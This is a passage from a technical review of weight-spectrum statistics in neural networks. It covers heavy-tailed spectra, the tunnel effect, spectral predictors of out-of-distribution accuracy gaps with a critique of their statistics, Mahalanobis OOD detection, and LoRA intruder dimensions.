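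### Heavy-tailed spectra and ordinary accuracy

The best-known attempt to judge a network from its weights alone uses the shape of the spectrum. The squared singular values of a weight matrix are the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $W^\top W$. In a matrix of independent random numbers, these eigenvalues end at a sharp upper edge. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reported that networks trained on ImageNet or on text have a long tail of large eigenvalues instead, which roughly follows a power law:

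$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\rho(\lambda)$ is the density of eigenvalues near $\lambda$. With $\alpha=2$, there are a tenth as many eigenvalues above 10 as above 1, and with $\alpha=4$ there are a thousandth as many. The law implies that the $k$-th largest eigenvalue falls as $k^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$. If all 1,000 eigenvalues in a spectrum followed the law, the stable rank would be about 7.5 at $\alpha=2$ and 149 at $\alpha=4$, so a smaller exponent means a more concentrated spectrum.

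Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, expected better networks to have smaller exponents, which they interpret as a sign of correlations at many scales in the weights. To compare whole networks, they average over the $L$ layers and give more weight to layers with a large top eigenvalue:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac1L\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\log\lambda_{\max,l}.$$

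The analysis used only published weights and reported ImageNet accuracies. Among 19 ResNets, $\hat\alpha$ accounted for 89% of the variation in test error, compared with 74% for the average log spectral norm. Among six VGG networks, the spectral norm accounted for more of the variation, 98% compared with 92%. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, had already reported a similar relation within families of networks. The networks in such a family differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones are usually more accurate, so any statistic that changes steadily with depth would predict accuracy well.

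None of these results concerns distribution shift. A statistic that tracks ordinary accuracy may seem to predict how networks cope with shift, because accuracy on shifted data often rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data. On the ImageNetV2 line, a network with 60% accuracy on the original test set loses 13.6 points and one with 80% loses 11.4. A statistic that ranks networks on this line by ordinary accuracy therefore also ranks them by OOD gap. To add information, a spectral statistic would have to predict which networks do better on shifted data than the line predicts.

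### The tunnel effect

Evidence from activations bears more directly on new data. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets. They attached a linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer and measured the layer's numerical rank, which is the number of singular values of the activations' covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest.

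In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7 of 19. The later layers added little accuracy, and the numerical rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues call these later layers the tunnel. In a ResNet-34, the tunnel began at layer 20 of 34. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel. The fall in rank appeared within the first 75 steps of training.

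The researchers tested the layers on new data by keeping the CIFAR-10 networks fixed and training probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy was highest just before the tunnel and then fell along with the numerical rank.

An experiment on forgetting gives stronger evidence that the tunnel discards useful information. The researchers trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which lowered its accuracy on the first five from 92.0% to 50.8%. Retraining the final classifier on the tunnel's output raised this to only 56.1%, while attaching the classifier directly to the layers before the tunnel raised it to 74.4%. Those layers still contained information about the first task that a linear classifier could no longer use after the tunnel had processed it.

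Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, found that the tunnel effect depends heavily on the training data. They trained 64 networks, mostly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes. For each new dataset, they divided the probe accuracy at the network's second-to-last layer by the best at any layer. By this measure, 39 networks had strong tunnels, keeping less than 80% of the best accuracy on average, and four had almost no tunnel.

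Training on more classes preserved accuracy the most, followed by data augmentation. Networks trained with random crops and flips kept 78% of their best accuracy, compared with 64% for those trained without. Higher resolution also helped. In one VGG-style network, accuracy on new data began to fall at layer 9 with 32-pixel images and at layer 13 with 224-pixel images. Masarczyk and colleagues had linked tunnels to having too many parameters for the task, but this had only a minor effect here. Harun and colleagues found a tunnel in only one of the widely used networks trained on all of ImageNet, ResNet-50. The effect is therefore real, but it is partly due to the small images and few classes that researchers were using when they discovered it.

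### A different statistic for each group

Measuring a tunnel requires data and labels, but Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, claim that released weights alone are enough to rank pretrained networks of the same kind by their OOD gap. They studied 116 networks for images, text, audio, proteins and other data, and sorted them into 15 groups by architecture and training objective. They froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its features with familiar data, and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost on shifted data.

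For each group, they chose the spectral statistic that best tracked this loss. They then left out one network at a time, computed the rank correlation on the rest and took the median. The table shows the result for eight of the groups, along with the correlation computed the same way for the number of parameters. A positive value means networks with a higher statistic tend to lose more accuracy. "Noise-like spectrum" measures how closely the weights' spectrum resembles that of a random matrix.

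| Group | Statistic | Networks | Correlation with gap | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and similar language models | Mean log Frobenius norm | 16 | +0.714 | +0.584 |
| BERT and similar language models | Mean stable rank | 10 | +0.808 | +0.299 |
| Protein models trained like BERT | Mean stable rank | 11 | −0.891 | +0.149 |
| CLIP and similar | Noise-like spectrum | 6 | +0.750 | −0.865 |
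| Vision transformers trained on labels | Noise-like spectrum | 7 | +0.714 | −0.950 |
| Swin, a multi-scale vision transformer | Noise-like spectrum | 8 | +0.893 | −0.750 |
| Convolutional image classifiers | Variation of stable rank between layers | 7 | −0.829 | −0.918 |
| Mamba-2, a language model without standard attention | Mean exponent $\alpha$ | 5 | −1.000 | +1.000 |

The average correlation, ignoring signs, was 0.824 within the 15 groups, but only 0.245 when the researchers chose one statistic for all 116 networks. Within groups, the chosen statistics put 92% of pairs of networks in the right order. Bae and colleagues attribute the difference to correlations that change sign between groups. A high stable rank goes with a larger gap among BERT-like language models and a smaller one among protein models, so the trends cancel when pooled. They report that Martin and Mahoney found in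 2021 that the link between spectra and ordinary accuracy can also reverse between types of network.

The comparison between 0.824 and 0.245 exaggerates the benefit of grouping. Different groups faced different shifts, such as heavy noise on ImageNet pictures or sleep recordings from new people, and nobody would expect one statistic to rank losses across such different tasks. Smaller groups also produce higher correlations by chance, especially when the researcher can choose the statistic and its sign. Four of the groups have only five networks, and only four have ten or more. With five networks, an unrelated statistic has a 13% chance of a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. With ten independent statistics, the chance that at least one reaches that level is about 76%. The statistics the researchers tried are related to one another, so the true chance is lower. Leaving out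 one network at a time does not solve the problem, because the researchers used every network when they chose the statistic. They acknowledge that their significance tests do not correct for this choice.

The selection of networks raises a similar concern. Bae and colleagues excluded four networks, including two small protein models, because these networks did not fit the trend in their groups. An appendix table based on an earlier list of networks gives a correlation of +0.750 for the protein group, compared with −0.891 now. Both figures appear to be the same statistic. If so, the sign of the correlation depends on which protein models are in the list.

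Parameter count does at least as well as the chosen statistic in six groups: CLIP, vision transformers trained on labels, convolutional networks and three families of language models without standard attention. Bae and colleagues still count two of these as wins for the spectrum, because the correlation with size does not have the sign they expected of the spectral statistic. But a negative correlation is just as useful for choosing a robust network. Over all groups, parameter count averaged 0.686 and mean stable rank 0.724. Choosing a separate statistic for each group improved on the best single one by about 0.1. The reported baselines do not include accuracy on familiar data, which was the most important comparison for circuit alignment. Without it, we can't tell whether the spectrum predicts robustness or only how good a network is in general.

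The groups also depend on more than architecture and training objective, since the BERT-like language and protein models share both but have opposite signs. Bae and colleagues attribute such reversals to the training data. If they are right, a user must know the correct sign for a new kind of data in advance. They advise calibrating the sign on at least four similar networks, which requires measuring those networks' losses first.

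### New model families

Recording predictions in advance would prevent researchers from choosing a statistic after seeing the results. Bae and colleagues report three tests in which they fixed the statistic and its sign before measuring the gap. The strongest test used 11 networks for brain recordings and found a correlation of +0.822. The other two each compared only two networks, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right. The larger network was more robust in both pairs, so a prediction based on size alone would also have been correct.

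One of these pairs was the protein models AMPLIFY-120M and AMPLIFY-350M. The fixed sign correctly predicted that the larger model would lose less accuracy (13.2 points compared with 26.7). The researchers had also recorded a prediction of how each model would rank among known protein models. They predicted that the larger one would be fragile, but it was the most robust of them all. The test therefore supports the direction of the relation but not the calibration needed to judge a single network.

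### Does narrowing the gap improve accuracy?

Bae and colleagues also changed the spectrum of the features directly. In 22 language models, they kept only the 64 strongest singular directions of the feature matrix, which has one row per example. This reduced the OOD gap by 24%, and the models kept 87.5% of their accuracy on familiar data.

As with the compressed language models, a smaller drop can hide lower accuracy. After changes of this size, a model that got 80% right on familiar data and 60% on shifted data would get 70% and 54.8%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15.2 while both accuracies fell. Accuracy on shifted data would rise only if the original gap was more than about half of the accuracy on familiar data. In a related experiment on 13 language models, the researchers report an average gain of 0.8 points under shift, with a loss of 30.8 points in ordinary accuracy. They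 acknowledge that they have not yet separated the smaller gap from that loss.

A second intervention edited the weights of the four layers that a spectral statistic ranked as most fragile. In nine of ten language models, this narrowed the gap more than editing random layers did, so the statistic seems to carry some information about layers. But in BERT, editing these layers reduced the gap by 22.4 points, and editing the layers that looked least fragile still reduced it by 15.0, so most of the benefit came from the editing method rather than the choice of layers.

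### Does low rank help or hurt?

Bae and colleagues support their method with a theorem that links a higher stable rank of the features to a larger OOD gap. This seems to contradict the tunnel effect, where accuracy on new data falls as rank falls, but the two results use different measures of rank and different tests.

The theorem assumes that a shift adds random noise of equal strength in every feature direction, and that each direction is about equally informative about the classes. Let $x_k$ be the squared singular values of the feature matrix and $\varepsilon$ the penalty on large weights in the linear classifier. The classifier's margin relative to the noise is then proportional to

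$$G=\frac{\sum_k x_k/(x_k+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_k/(x_k+\varepsilon)^2}} .$$

To use a weak direction, the classifier has to give it a large weight, which also amplifies the noise. The table shows the effect of adding ten directions when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| Squared singular values | Stable rank | Numerical rank | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of size 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Ten of size 1, ten of size 0.01 | 10.1 | 20 | 0.92 |
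| Twenty of size 1 | 20 | 20 | 4.47 |

Adding weak directions greatly harms the classifier but barely changes the stable rank, while adding strong ones doubles the stable rank and makes the classifier more robust. The theorem covers only the addition of weak directions, and Bae and colleagues say that it does not apply to arbitrary changes in stable rank. The numerical rank that Masarczyk and colleagues used counts weak and strong directions equally, so a tunnel could halve the numerical rank without changing the stable rank much.

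The tests differ even more. Masarczyk and colleagues trained their probes on labelled examples of new classes, so a probe could learn which weak directions were useful. If the tunnel has removed those directions, retraining the probe cannot recover them. Bae and colleagues trained the classifier only on familiar data, so it could not learn which directions the shift would disturb. Compressing the features can therefore make a fixed classifier less sensitive to noise while making the features less useful for a new task. This explanation fits Masarczyk and colleagues' finding that, of the new datasets they tried, the tunnel did least harm on one that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its photographs from ImageNet.

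The theorem is still weak support for the weight statistics. Bae and colleagues measured the features before and after editing weights in two cases. In both, the gap shrank but the stable rank of the features rose, which is the opposite of what the theorem suggests. One step from weights to features also looks wrong. For GPT-like models, they assume that the $k$-th squared singular value falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller exponent means a higher stable rank, whereas a smaller value of the exponent that Martin and colleagues fit means a lower one.

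Weak directions can help with a third task, detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) studied detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, with each direction $i$ weighted by $1/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of familiar data in that direction. Directions in which familiar data hardly vary therefore count most. For one vision transformer, these directions gave the best detection. Across many networks, the spectrum of within-class variation, combined with an estimate of the features' local dimension, predicted how well such detectors worked. Accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict this, so a network could be good at flagging shifted images without being good at classifying them.

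### What fine-tuning adds to the spectrum

A downloaded network's spectrum can change again before anyone uses it, because people often fine-tune networks, which means training them further on a narrower task. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns only a correction of rank $r$:

$$W=W_0+\frac{a}{r}\,BA ,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $a$ is a constant that sets the size of the correction. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and $r=16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

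Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after LoRA and full fine-tuning. They call a singular vector of the new matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Such vectors can exist even though the original ones span the whole space, because in 4,096 dimensions a vector can have a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

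The researchers examined the ten strongest singular vectors of each weight matrix in LLaMA2-7B and in the small language model RoBERTa. Full fine-tuning almost never created intruders among them and mostly made small changes to the existing directions. LoRA created many, and in LLaMA2-7B it did so at ranks up to at least 256. The LLaMA2-7B version trained on mathematics had none at rank 2,048. During training, an intruder's singular value gradually grew and the vector moved up the spectrum.

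Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders do harm by reducing the intruders' singular values after fine-tuning. The models became much better at predicting text like their original training data and lost little accuracy on the new task. Reducing other singular values did not have this effect. This is better causal evidence than most spectral studies offer, because the researchers changed specific directions in a trained network and measured the result. However, it concerns forgetting, which is worse performance on the data the model originally learned from, not on data that are new to it.

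Intruders also don't explain why full fine-tuning usually forgets more than LoRA, even when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. They are more useful for comparing LoRA models with each other. With some learning rates and values of $a$, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning despite nearly identical task accuracy, and the models that forgot least had the fewest intruders. When fine-tuned on several tasks in a row, LoRA models accumulated intruders and tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

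The rank of the correction was a poor predictor of a network's behaviour in both studies that examined it. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that its effective rank did not explain the differences in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Bae and colleagues varied LoRA's rank in 464 tests and found a correlation of only 0.008 between rank and the out-of-distribution (OOD) gap.
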